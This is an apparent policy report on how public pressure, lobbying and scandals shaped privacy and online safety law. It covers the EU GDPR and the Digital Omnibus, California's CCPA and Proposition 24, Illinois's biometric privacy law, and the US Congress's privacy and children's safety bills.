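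By 2009 the directive was badly out of date because it predated most commercial use of the internet. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, used process tracing to explain why the Commission wrote a strict replacement. They conclude that institutions specific to data protection had strengthened its advocates inside the Commission. Departments concerned with industry and the internal market had previously handled the subject, but the EU's Lisbon Treaty treated data protection as a fundamental right, which made the Commission's justice department the natural one to lead the reform. That department also provided the secretariat for the joint committee of data protection authorities.

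Companies took part in the Commission's preparations far more than anyone else. Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, counted 455 position papers in two public consultations, most of them from private interests. Yet the Commission mostly sided with privacy groups and the data protection authorities. It made "privacy by default" a binding duty, requiring services to start with their most protective settings, although Microsoft and the World Federation of Advertisers strongly criticized the idea. It included rights to have personal data erased and to move data between services, both of which had appeared in a 2009 paper from the European consumer organization BEUC. It also proposed fines of up to 2% of worldwide revenue, a type of penalty that companies had previously faced only under competition law. Companies' main success at this stage was the omission of collective lawsuits.

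Most of what later made the GDPR famous was therefore in the text more than sixteen months before Snowden's disclosures. Public concern may have encouraged the Commission, whose 2011 survey found that seven in ten Europeans worried about how companies might use the information people gave them. But the concern was vague, and no mass campaign was demanding a new law.

### What companies asked Parliament to change

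Companies then turned to the European Parliament. They hired people who knew it well, such as Erika Mann, who led Facebook's team in Brussels after fifteen years as a German member of the Parliament. American officials supported them, warning that the law would cost jobs and make it harder to fight crime. Companies objected most strongly to the fines and to anything that would help groups sue on behalf of many people. They also opposed mandatory assessments of risky data processing and a clause that made consent invalid when one side had much more power than the other, such as an employer over an employee.

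Companies also wanted looser rules for pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces a person's name, arguing that such data protects privacy. Hildén points out that it often protects very little, because a database with many other details can still identify the person. The advertising ID on an Android phone is only a code, but it can reveal more about someone than a social security number. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents US companies in Brussels, drafted a definition of pseudonymous data, and five center-right and conservative members of the Parliament submitted it word for word.

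Activists including Max Schrems exposed this copying on a website called Lobbyplag, which compared leaked lobbying papers with the members' amendments. They also rated about 3,150 amendments in the civil liberties committee, which was the lead committee, and judged that 40% would have weakened privacy, 30% would have strengthened it and the rest were neutral. Both sides copied, with Green and Pirate members taking text from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than thirty campaign groups, and from its Dutch member Bits of Freedom.

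By the end of May 2013 the civil liberties committee had postponed its vote, and other committees had issued opinions that reflected what companies wanted. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and negotiates it with the other parties. On May 29 he complained that all Parliament was doing was "to water down existing law". On June 6 the justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, said she would not accept less protection than the 1995 directive gave. Both wanted a strict law and had reason to sound alarmed, but they spoke before the leaks, so the leaks could not have influenced what they said. The Lobbyplag figures suggest that Parliament leaned toward the companies, though less than Albrecht's remark implies.

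### How the leaks changed the votes in Parliament

On June 7, 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* reported on PRISM, a program through which the NSA collected data from the servers of Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and others. The companies had been lobbying with the US government's support, and the reports made them look like its accomplices in spying on Europeans. Rossi found that press coverage of internet privacy tripled after the leaks, but the search terms covered far more than the GDPR, so the count is weak evidence of how many people were following the regulation.

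Reding and Albrecht linked the leaks to the reform. In July Reding called PRISM "a wake-up call" and presented the reform as Europe's answer. John Higgins, who ran the technology trade association DigitalEurope, complained that this confused two issues, since the leaks concerned surveillance by governments. He had a point, because the GDPR does not apply to national security agencies. But Reding's argument worked on the center-right, whose negotiator, Axel Voss, joined colleagues in calling for a clause against NSA surveillance. The committee approved a strengthened text by 48 votes to 1. Rossi dates this vote to November, but the EU's data protection supervisor welcomed it on October 22. Albrecht told *Time* magazine that the groups had needed only two hours to agree on his stricter amendments, which had surprised everybody. In March 2014 the full Parliament passed its version by 621 votes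 to 10.

Laurer and Seidl tested the effect of the leaks with discourse network analysis, which codes what people and organizations say about a proposal and links those who take the same positions. Hildén reports that their network had 103 actors. Before June 2013 the coalition supporting the GDPR was smaller and more loosely connected than the one opposing it, but afterwards it was the stronger and denser of the two. The method records only what people said, so it cannot show whether companies stopped lobbying or just became quieter in public.

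In *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) explain why American firms in particular lost influence. They argue that EU institutions worry about their legitimacy when the public is watching, and that campaigners can then discredit a position by pointing out that Google or Facebook holds it. In an earlier account of the research, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, Newman (2016) described using leaked business position papers to analyze five key components of the law. He found that the expertise, money and political connections that normally give American firms influence had become liabilities.

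These studies all look at a single law before and after a single shock, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the leaks from that of other changes in the same months. Members were also approaching the European elections of May 2014, and Albrecht might have built a majority anyway. The best evidence that the leaks influenced the law is an article Parliament added, which survives as Article 48 and limits when companies may hand Europeans' data to foreign courts and authorities. Its timing and subject are hard to explain without Snowden, so the evidence for this clause comes close to what Collier calls a smoking gun. For the strictness of the rest of Parliament's text, the leaks are the most likely explanation, but the evidence does not rule out others.

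### How national governments weakened the text

Parliament then had to settle a final text with the Council. Hildén sorted lobbyists' positions into rival camps, scored each version of the regulation on eleven issues, through to the final law, and compared them. The Council mostly sided with business and protected governments' own uses of personal data. It approved its position in June 2015 with only Austria and Slovakia against. Where the Council and Parliament disagreed, the final law usually followed the Council.

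| Issue | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Final law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide revenue | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Consent | Always explicit | Always explicit | Explicit only in certain cases, such as sensitive data |
| Using data without consent for a "legitimate interest" | The company's own interest | Also a third party's interest | Also a third party's, with direct marketing as an example |
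| Foreign demands for data | No special article | Invalid without a treaty | Similar article, with more exceptions |
| Complaints by campaign groups | Allowed | Allowed | Only with the person's authorization, unless national law permits more |

Germany's behavior shows how much public attention influenced governments. Before the leaks, Germany was among the governments most opposed to the regulation, along with Sweden and Britain. Afterwards, Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly supported it and blamed Britain for the delay. Yet when Lobbyplag's activists obtained 11,000 pages of Council documents, they found that most governments were still arguing for weaker privacy rights. The Council negotiated behind closed doors for more than a year after Parliament's vote, by which time the effect of the leaks had faded.

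A clause's similarity to a lobbying paper does not prove that lobbying caused it, since a government may have wanted the same thing for its own reasons. Even so, Hildén's conclusion that business prevailed on many points seems to contradict Newman's conclusion that civil society beat business. They disagree partly because they use different baselines. The GDPR is much stricter than the directive it replaced, and stricter than what Parliament looked likely to produce in May 2013, but on several points it is weaker than the Commission's draft. Even after the leaks, Parliament's version still contained concessions such as a separate category for pseudonymous data.

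### Which companies wanted a regulation

Businesses were also divided over the GDPR. Atikcan and Chalmers (2018), in *Choosing lobbying sides*, built a dataset of lobbying on the law and found that a firm's main line of business best explained which side it took. Finance and retail firms faced particular costs and lobbied against the law, but a larger and more varied group of firms with greater lobbying resources was on the other side.

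This is consistent with the leaked papers if many firms wanted a regulation but with weaker duties. A single European law would replace differing national laws. The most widely supported proposal was the "one-stop shop", which lets a company deal mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main European office. European telecommunications companies strongly supported applying the law to firms based abroad, because they competed with American technology companies that might otherwise escape it.

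Some regulation would very probably have passed without Snowden's leaks (perhaps an 85% chance), because the Commission, many firms and the data protection authorities were in favor. The leaks had more effect on the law's content. As a rough estimate, they raised the chance of a law clearly stricter than the 1995 directive from about 50% to about 80%. Public attention prevented much of the weakening that companies had been achieving, but it did not start the law.

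That estimate covers the leaks, not organized campaigning. Snowden wanted a worldwide debate about privacy and state surveillance, and was not campaigning for the GDPR. EDRi and its members were campaigning for it, but until June 2013 they were losing with largely the same arguments that later succeeded. Their contribution was to have sympathetic members of Parliament, a record of what lobbyists were doing and draft amendments ready when the mood changed. When Hildén ran plagiarism software on Parliament's final amendments, little text matched any lobbying paper, but the closest match was with EDRi's.

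In EDRi's *The four year battle for the protection of your data* (2018), Bits of Freedom attributes part of the campaigners' success to Albrecht's commitment and the leaks, which makes its account more believable. The leaks would probably have changed some votes even without the campaigners, because Reding and Albrecht were already in office, but the campaigners would probably have saved much less without the leaks.

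### Complaints and fines since 2018

Groups that had campaigned for the law became some of its most important enforcers. Schrems had complained about Facebook to Ireland's data protection authority in 2011, long before the GDPR applied. After the leaks he filed a new complaint, arguing that the NSA's access to Facebook's data made it unlawful to send Europeans' data to the United States. The Irish authority rejected it, Schrems went to court, and in October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, the agreement that had permitted such transfers. The court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020.

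In 2017 Schrems founded noyb (short for "none of your business"), a nonprofit in Vienna that files privacy complaints. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb accused Google and three Facebook services of forcing users to consent. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that had also campaigned for the law, filed complaints on behalf of about 10,000 people. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million after complaints from both groups.

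The cases in Ireland went much more slowly. Meta, Google, Apple and many other American companies have their European headquarters there, so the one-stop shop makes the Irish authority responsible for most of the largest cases. It fined Meta €390 million over noyb's complaints in January 2023, more than four and a half years after noyb filed them. The Irish authority had initially accepted Meta's legal argument, but the board of all the national authorities had overruled it. By the end of that year Meta was asking its European users to consent to personalized advertising or pay a monthly fee. In May 2023 the Irish authority also fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States, in a dispute that Schrems had begun ten years earlier, and Meta appealed.

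Large fines have continued. In 2026 a Microsoft subsidiary had to pay a record fine over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org. But enforcement has depended heavily on a few persistent groups and on whether one national authority was willing to act. The EU acknowledged the delays in November 2025, when it adopted a separate regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border cases.

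### The Digital Omnibus

The main threat to the law's durability came from the Commission, which had written it. On November 19, 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several EU digital laws, with a companion bill on the AI Act. Commission officials cited a report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, on Europe's weak competitiveness. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the bill would let companies rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI systems on personal data, under certain conditions, and would reduce the number of cookie banners.

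The bill also reopened the 2013 argument about pseudonymous data. Under the Commission's proposal, such data would no longer count as personal data for a company that lacked the means to identify the people concerned. A study for a Parliament committee found in February 2026 that the proposals tended to weaken data protection, as reported in Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*.

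National governments, which had weakened the GDPR in 2015, opposed the new definition of personal data from February 2026. They kept the existing one in the position they agreed on October 21, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the data protection authorities had objected too. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". This resistance came largely from officials and was not driven by a leak on the scale of Snowden's. The same kind of institutional support had produced the strong draft of 2012.

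The Council did accept other parts of the bill. Its position would allow companies to use sensitive personal data to develop AI, with added safeguards, and would make it easier for organizations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Uber drivers have used requests for personal data to defend their rights at work. A study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights, netzpolitik.org reported in November. Supporters of looser rules have also objected to the Council's position. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

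Parliament had not agreed its position by late October 2026, and it cannot start negotiations with the Council until it does. Two committees share responsibility for the bill. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian rapporteur, has publicly questioned a change that would let AI systems process sensitive data to detect bias. The industry committee's rapporteur is Aura Salla, a Finnish member who used to lobby for Meta. In a letter, Transparency International EU and other watchdogs asked the committee to replace her (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*). Campaigners no longer have the advantage they had in 2013, when the lead drafter was a committed privacy advocate.

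They are using some of the same methods, though. The *Ranking* that noyb published on October 12 grades more than 1,000 amendments and names the members who proposed them. The center-right European People's Party scored worst, while the Greens, the Left and the Socialists were the only groups with clearly positive scores. Lobbyplag found a similar division in 2013. The ratings come from an opponent of the bill, but they suggest that privacy law still divides Parliament along party lines when no scandal pushes the center-right toward stricter rules.

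### Outcome of the campaign for the GDPR

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did a government adopt a binding rule? | Yes. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied in every member state since May 2018. |
| Did it keep what campaigners asked for? | Partly. It kept large fines, erasure rights and privacy by default, but the Council loosened the rules on consent and "legitimate interest". |
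| Did officials enforce it? | Yes, but unevenly. Authorities have issued very large fines, often after complaints from campaign groups and years of delay. |
| Did it last? | So far. The Council has rejected a narrower definition of personal data but supports looser rules for AI, and Parliament has yet to decide. |

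## Privacy law in California and in the US Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Federal privacy laws cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records, and leave most of what websites, apps and data brokers collect to the states. In 2018 California became the first state to pass a general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, forced the legislature to act by qualifying a stricter initiative for the ballot, then withdrew it when legislators passed the CCPA as a compromise.

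### A failed bill and a paid petition

The legislature had considered a narrower privacy bill the year before. AB 375, written by Assemblyman Ed Chau, would have required internet providers to get customers' consent before selling their browsing history. The EFF, a digital rights group, cited 80% voter support for the bill's goal. Google and Facebook joined the phone and cable companies in opposing it, and it never got a vote (Morris, 2017, *California Planned on Strengthening Internet Privacy. It Didn't*).

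Mactaggart had become interested in privacy when a Google engineer told him at a party that people would be alarmed by how much the company knew about them. He worked with Rick Arney, a friend in finance, and Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer and former CIA analyst. The initiative they filed in October 2017 would have let Californians learn which categories of data a large business held about them and who had received it, tell the business to stop selling their data, and sue it for any violation.

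To qualify, the initiative needed 365,880 valid signatures, or 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. The campaign turned in about 629,000 in May 2018. It had raised $3.05 million, 98% of it from Mactaggart, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*. That is a little under $5 per signature submitted. The opposing committee, which the California Chamber of Commerce sponsored, raised $2.15 million, including $200,000 each from Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon.

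In March 2018, while canvassers were collecting signatures, newspapers reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. After the scandal, canvassers had only to mention data privacy to get people to sign, Arney told Confessore (2018) in *The Unlikely Activists Who Took On Silicon Valley*. In April Facebook announced that it would stop funding the committee opposing the initiative. But its lobbyists kept working against the initiative, according to emails obtained for The Intercept's *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California's Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (2018).

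The initiative would probably have qualified without the scandal, since Mactaggart was paying for the signatures and collected far more than he needed. The scandal had more effect on the companies, which now had to expect to lose the vote.

### Why companies accepted a law they disliked

Companies had stopped the 2017 bill by persuading a few legislative leaders, but nobody in the legislature could block a qualified initiative. To defeat one, companies would have had to persuade millions of voters, in a campaign that people in Sacramento expected to cost $100 million or more. Food companies had won such a campaign against GMO labels in California in 2012. But state law requires campaign advertisements to name their largest donors, and The Intercept reported that Google and Amazon were nervous about being publicly tied to an attack on privacy.

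A loss at the ballot would also have been hard for the initiative's opponents to reverse. Any change to the initiative would then have needed a 70% vote in both houses of the legislature, according to Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*, whereas the legislature could change an ordinary law by simple majority.

The companies most feared the private right of action, which would have let consumers sue without proving harm. The law firm Hunton put the damages at up to $3,000 per violation. At $1,000 per user, a violation that affected a million users could have cost a company $1 billion. Mactaggart told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that industry lobbyists kept telling him they could accept most of the text but hated this provision.

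Mactaggart also had reasons to settle. His consultants had warned him how much the companies could spend, and he had failed to find other large donors. A 2014 state law let sponsors withdraw an initiative until the day the state certified the ballot, which in 2018 was June 28. Without that law, he would have had nothing to offer the legislature once the initiative qualified. Another rule required legislators to publish a bill 72 hours before the final vote, so the text had to be ready by June 25.

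Chau and a state senator, Robert Hertzberg, sent Mactaggart a first draft in June, but he rejected it because it had no real enforcement. Hertzberg then invited him to mark it up. They reached a deal after a twelve-hour call, and the next morning Hertzberg told the technology lobbyists to accept it or leave the decision to the voters. That Friday Mactaggart noticed that somebody had altered a clause so that it would have gutted what remained of the right to sue. He called off the deal until Hertzberg had the clause fixed.

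On June 28 the new AB 375 passed the Assembly 69 to 0 and the Senate 36 to 0, Capitol Weekly reported. Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

| Issue | Initiative | Law passed in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by individuals | For almost any violation | Only for data breaches, at $100 to $750 per violation |
| Seeing one's own data | Categories only | The data itself |
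| Deleting data | No right | Right to delete data the person provided |
| Who received the data | Names of the companies | Types of company |
| Charging more to people who opt out of sales | Forbidden | Allowed if the price reflects the value of the data |
| Selling children's data | Opt-in consent under age 13 | Opt-in consent under age 16 |
| Later changes | 70% of both houses | Simple majority |

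In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in October 2018 (*Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart*), Mactaggart defended the trade, arguing that consumers had gained several rights the initiative lacked. Ross thought the trade was a mistake. She told the IAPP that the law covered only the sale of data, although most companies share data without selling it, and that campaigners had given up the "hammer" that made legislators listen. The three had agreed to settle such disputes by majority vote, and she lost two to one.

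Her worry was reasonable, because within six weeks more than 30 industry groups had signed *Business Community Requests to Be Included in AB 375 Clean-Up Legislation* (2018). They thanked legislators for getting the initiative off the ballot, then asked them to delay the law until a year after the attorney general finished writing regulations. They also asked them to exclude pseudonymous data, as companies had asked the European Parliament to do. Legislators refused most of these requests in 2018, and Mactaggart testified that the law remained substantially intact.

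The evidence that the initiative caused the law is unusually good. A bill with the same number and author as the law had failed nine months earlier, and much the same legislators then passed a broader one unanimously. The Internet Association, which represented Google and Facebook, announced that it would not block the bill "because it prevents the even-worse ballot initiative from becoming law in California". This is close to Collier's smoking gun, since the companies had no reason to credit a campaign they opposed. The Cambridge Analytica scandal alone does not explain the law, because the scandal was national and neither Congress nor any other state passed a general privacy law that year. As a rough estimate, California had less than a 5% chance of passing one in 2018 without the initiative, and about an 80% chance with it. The effect over a decade is smaller, because California would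 probably have passed one eventually.

### Proposition 24 and the privacy agency

In 2019 companies asked the legislature for more amendments. One of the initiative's drafters told The Markup that some passed, including concessions to insurers and the car industry. Hertzberg, who had worked to keep the first initiative off the ballot, now urged Mactaggart to write a second and take it to a vote, according to the Benton Institute's *The Fight Over the Fight Over California's Privacy Future*.

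This became Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act. It extended the right to opt out of the sale of personal data to cover sharing it for advertising, which closed the gap Ross had complained about. It let people correct their data and limit how companies use sensitive information, such as their health or precise location. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first American regulator devoted to privacy, with a budget of at least $10 million a year. Legislators can still amend the law by simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. Proposition 24 did not restore the broad right to sue.

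A July 2020 poll for the campaign found 81% support for Proposition 24 (Yes on Prop 24, 2020), but only 56% of voters approved it in November, even though technology companies did not mount an expensive campaign against it. Much of the open opposition came from the left, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in California and Ross, who objected that companies could still charge people for privacy.

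In 2022 the attorney general brought the first public case under the 2018 law, and the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million. The California Privacy Protection Agency issued its first fine under the law in 2025, when the carmaker Honda paid $632,500. Its fines have since grown. In November 2026 the delivery company FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). FedEx had shared website visitors' data with advertisers without telling them or letting them opt out (Law360, *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*). A week later the rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026).

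These cases concern the kind of hidden data sharing that Mactaggart set out to stop. But the sums are tiny for companies of this size. Ireland's largest fine against Meta was about 400 times what FedEx paid. The agency also pursues data brokers, which trade in the personal data of people they have no dealings with. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a $36,400 fine for a broker that registered late. The broker also had to honor deletion requests that people submit through a new state tool.

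### A rich sponsor or the public?

The 2018 campaign had little in common with a popular movement. Mactaggart supplied nearly all the money, and paid canvassers gathered the signatures. The EFF and the ACLU did not endorse the initiative, partly because it let people opt out of data sales instead of requiring companies to ask first. Mactaggart thought most people would simply click "I agree" if Google or Facebook asked. Voters may have preferred the stricter approach. In a later poll published by the ACLU of Northern California, *California Voters Overwhelmingly Support Stronger Consumer Privacy Protections, New Data Shows*, 94% supported requiring companies to get permission before sharing personal information. That figure is probably inflated, because the ACLU was campaigning for such a bill and few people oppose being asked for permission. In any case, the public did not choose between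 the two approaches, and three people decided to give up the right to sue.

Mactaggart has also kept influence over how California applies the law. He sits on the five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, according to its *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026). Ashkan Soltani, a technologist he hired to help draft the initiative, was the agency's first executive director.

Money alone would not have been enough, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018) describes two other deals that legislators made to remove initiatives from the ballot on the day the privacy law passed. The soda industry had spent more than $7 million gathering signatures for an initiative that would have made all local taxes harder to pass. It withdrew the initiative in return for a twelve-year ban on new local soda taxes, to the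 dismay of public health groups, which had no part in the talks. Paint companies had filed an initiative to avoid the cost of cleaning up lead paint. They withdrew it in return for only a promise to shelve three bills that legislators had introduced to punish them for filing it.

A sponsor's leverage seems to depend on how much legislators and opponents fear the vote. Soda companies could frighten cities and unions with a tax measure that voters might well have liked, but paint companies had less leverage because few people wanted to rescue them. Mactaggart's threat was strong because his opponents' polling showed that Californians were worried about privacy. The 2018 law is therefore a case of public pressure, though the public's part was only the threat of its vote, and a wealthy man decided what to ask for. Mactaggart acknowledged that wealth gives such sponsors enormous leverage, but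 argued that citizens needed ballot initiatives because companies such as AT&T already had a grip on the legislature.

### Why Congress has not passed a privacy law

Americans cannot put a federal law to a vote by petition, so supporters of a national privacy law have to get it through Congress. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. Companies also came to want a federal law after California passed the CCPA, and within three months large technology companies were telling senators that they favored federal safeguards. Mactaggart said in The Intercept's *Big Tech Is Appealing to Congress* (2018) that he feared Congress would override his law at the companies' request.

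Both parties say they want a federal privacy law, but they have been stuck on two provisions. Republicans and most companies want federal law to replace state laws and only government agencies to enforce it. Most Democrats and privacy groups want states to be free to pass stricter laws and individuals to be able to sue.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise that would have overridden most state privacy laws, with exceptions that included Illinois's biometric law, and allowed limited private lawsuits after two years. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, which was further than any general privacy bill had got before. Both opponents were California Democrats. California's governor and its new privacy agency also objected to losing the state's law. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another Californian, said the bill did not guarantee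 the same protections as California's law and never brought it to the floor. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, considered its enforcement too weak.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, released a new compromise bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. It too combined preemption with a private right of action. This time House Republican leaders objected, mainly to letting people sue. In June the sponsors removed protections against discrimination by algorithms. In response, civil rights groups withdrew their support, and the Republican leaders still objected. On June 27 the committee canceled its vote minutes before the meeting was due to start.

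House Republicans tried again in 2026 with the SECURE Data Act, which would replace 22 state laws with one national standard, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). At a June hearing, supporters argued that a single standard would help small businesses. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chair, said the United States was "competing with China to innovate" and not with Europe to regulate. Democrats said the bill would weaken stronger state laws such as California's. Only one of the four witnesses pictured in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) came from a privacy group. In *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September, but the country still had no general privacy law.

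Vermont's GMO labeling law led Congress to pass a weaker national rule within weeks of the law taking effect, because food companies urgently wanted one and Vermont had only one of the 435 House members. California, by contrast, has 52, and in 2022 one of them was Speaker. Its privacy law gave companies a reason to want federal legislation, but the state's powerful delegation had a reason to defend the law. The same conflict over federal preemption now surrounds California's AI safety laws.

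Broad support in polls has not helped to settle these disputes. Voters say they want privacy protected, but few have a view on preemption or on who may sue, so a member of Congress risks little by opposing a bill over either issue. Bargaining over these details has remained what Culpepper would call quiet politics.

### Illinois passed a strict law quietly

Strict rules can pass without much public attention. In 2008 the Illinois legislature passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act with little press coverage and no organized opposition from technology companies. Legislators were responding to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, because it was unclear who would end up with the prints. The law requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints, or face or hand scans, and it lets people sue for $1,000 for each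 negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

For years hardly anyone used the law. In 2015 Facebook users sued over a feature that recognized faces in uploaded photos. In 2016, weeks after a judge let the case proceed, Terry Link, the law's original sponsor, proposed an amendment to exclude digital photographs and attached it to a bill about unclaimed property. Link told Confessore that a lawyer for Facebook had given him the language, though Facebook said it had only made suggestions. Link withdrew the amendment after national privacy groups protested.

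A judge approved Facebook's $650 million settlement in 2021. Google later settled a similar case for $100 million, and TikTok settled one for $92 million. In 2023 the state supreme court ruled that a company violated the law each time it scanned someone without consent. The hamburger chain White Castle, which had its employees scan their fingerprints, estimated that it could owe $17 billion. Business groups lobbied for relief, and in August 2024 the state limited each person to one recovery per company, regardless of the number of scans. Individuals can still sue, and companies still need consent.

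Culpepper's theory can explain this case if it is slightly amended to say that business wins quiet fights only when managers are paying attention. In 2008 few companies collected biometric data, so most had no reason to pay attention. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Facebook users, told Confessore that Illinois has its law only because it acted before Silicon Valley began trying to control state legislation. When Washington State passed its law in 2017, the companies were paying attention, and that law excludes data taken from photographs. Campaigners may therefore do best to seek rules before an industry has much to lose from them, even if few voters care yet.

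Illinois also illustrates why companies bargained so hard over lawsuits in California. One group of users there won more than 200 times as much from Facebook as California's agency obtained from FedEx. State officials can also win large sums. Texas, which allows only its attorney general to sue under its 2009 biometric law, won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024. But no Texas attorney general brought a case under that law until 2022, whereas Illinois residents could sue without waiting for an official to act.

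### Outcomes in California, Illinois and Congress

| Question | California | Illinois | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a government adopt a binding rule? | Yes, in 2018 and by popular vote in 2020. | Yes, in 2008. | No. The 2022 and 2024 bills never reached a floor vote. |
| Did it keep what campaigners asked for? | Mostly. People can see, delete and stop the sale of their data, but can sue only over data breaches. | Yes, including consent and the right to sue. | No law to judge. |
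| Did officials enforce it? | Yes, from 2022, with fines that are small for large companies. | Individuals did, with settlements of up to $650 million. | No law to enforce. |
| Did it last? | So far. Voters strengthened it in 2020, but a federal law could override it. | Yes, though a 2024 amendment sharply reduced the damages. | No law to preserve. |

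## Children's online safety laws in the United States

Protecting children online has more support in Congress than almost any other demand on technology companies. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give platforms a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users, known as a duty of care. The House never voted on it, and it is still not law. States have passed their own laws, but judges have blocked many of them. In 2026 the biggest changes came from lawsuits, which forced Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to accept limits that Congress had never imposed.

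### From the Facebook documents to a 91–3 vote

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents from Facebook, as Meta was then called. In one of them, 32% of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager. In October she told a Senate subcommittee that the company put profit before children's safety. In February 2022 two members of that subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

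The senators wrote the bill in response to Haugen's documents, so the link between the scandal and the proposal is clear. Snowden's leaks, by contrast, rescued a bill that already existed.

Parents whose children had died became the bill's most effective lobbyists. Some of the children had killed themselves after online bullying or sexual blackmail, and others had taken drugs bought through an app. At a rally in May 2026, parents chanted "Mark it up!" at Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, to press for a committee vote. Cruz already supported the bill but had not scheduled the vote, according to CT Mirror (2026), a Connecticut news site. The committee voted three months later, and one senator asked whether the parents in the room could stand and say their children's names.

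The parents had less influence in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson said he had free-speech concerns about the Senate's text. A House committee approved a weaker version in September 2024, but it never reached the floor, and KOSA expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The House and Senate bills of 2026

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in May 2025. That September, former Meta researchers gave the Senate new testimony about harm to children, and Blumenthal used it to revive the campaign for the bill, CT Mirror (2025) reported. Meanwhile, House Republicans rewrote the bill at least three times in two years, partly to win over their own members and partly to prepare for legal challenges, according to The Washington Times (2026).

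The result was the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined a dozen bills and left out the duty of care. On June 29, 2026, the House passed it 267 to 117 under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, a threshold it cleared by 11 votes. The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, with the duty of care included, by voice vote on August 5.

| Issue | Senate bill (KOSA) | House bill (KIDS Act) |
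|---|---|---|
| What platforms must do | Use reasonable care in designing their products | Adopt and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" |
| Harms covered | Include eating disorders, depression, anxiety, compulsive use, drug abuse and sexual abuse | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception |
| Stricter state laws | Allowed | Allowed |

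The House list mostly covers things that other people do to children through a platform. The Senate list also covers what the platform's own design may do to them, such as keeping them scrolling at night. Haugen's documents made these design harms famous. The House bill addresses compulsive use separately by requiring platforms to offer controls that limit the features encouraging it. A parent or child would have to use those controls, whereas a duty of care would make the company responsible for the design.

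Blumenthal and Blackburn called the House bill "dead on arrival". The full Senate does not appear to have voted on KOSA since August. Hagen (2026) reported in *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck* that Congress returned from the November elections with about three weeks to work through a long list, starting with funding the government. Any bill that has not passed by early January expires. The duty of care has perhaps a 5% chance of becoming law before then.

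Democrats won both chambers in those elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This may not settle the dispute, because Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the responsible House committee, negotiated the KIDS Act compromise, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, opposes it.

### What has stopped the duty of care

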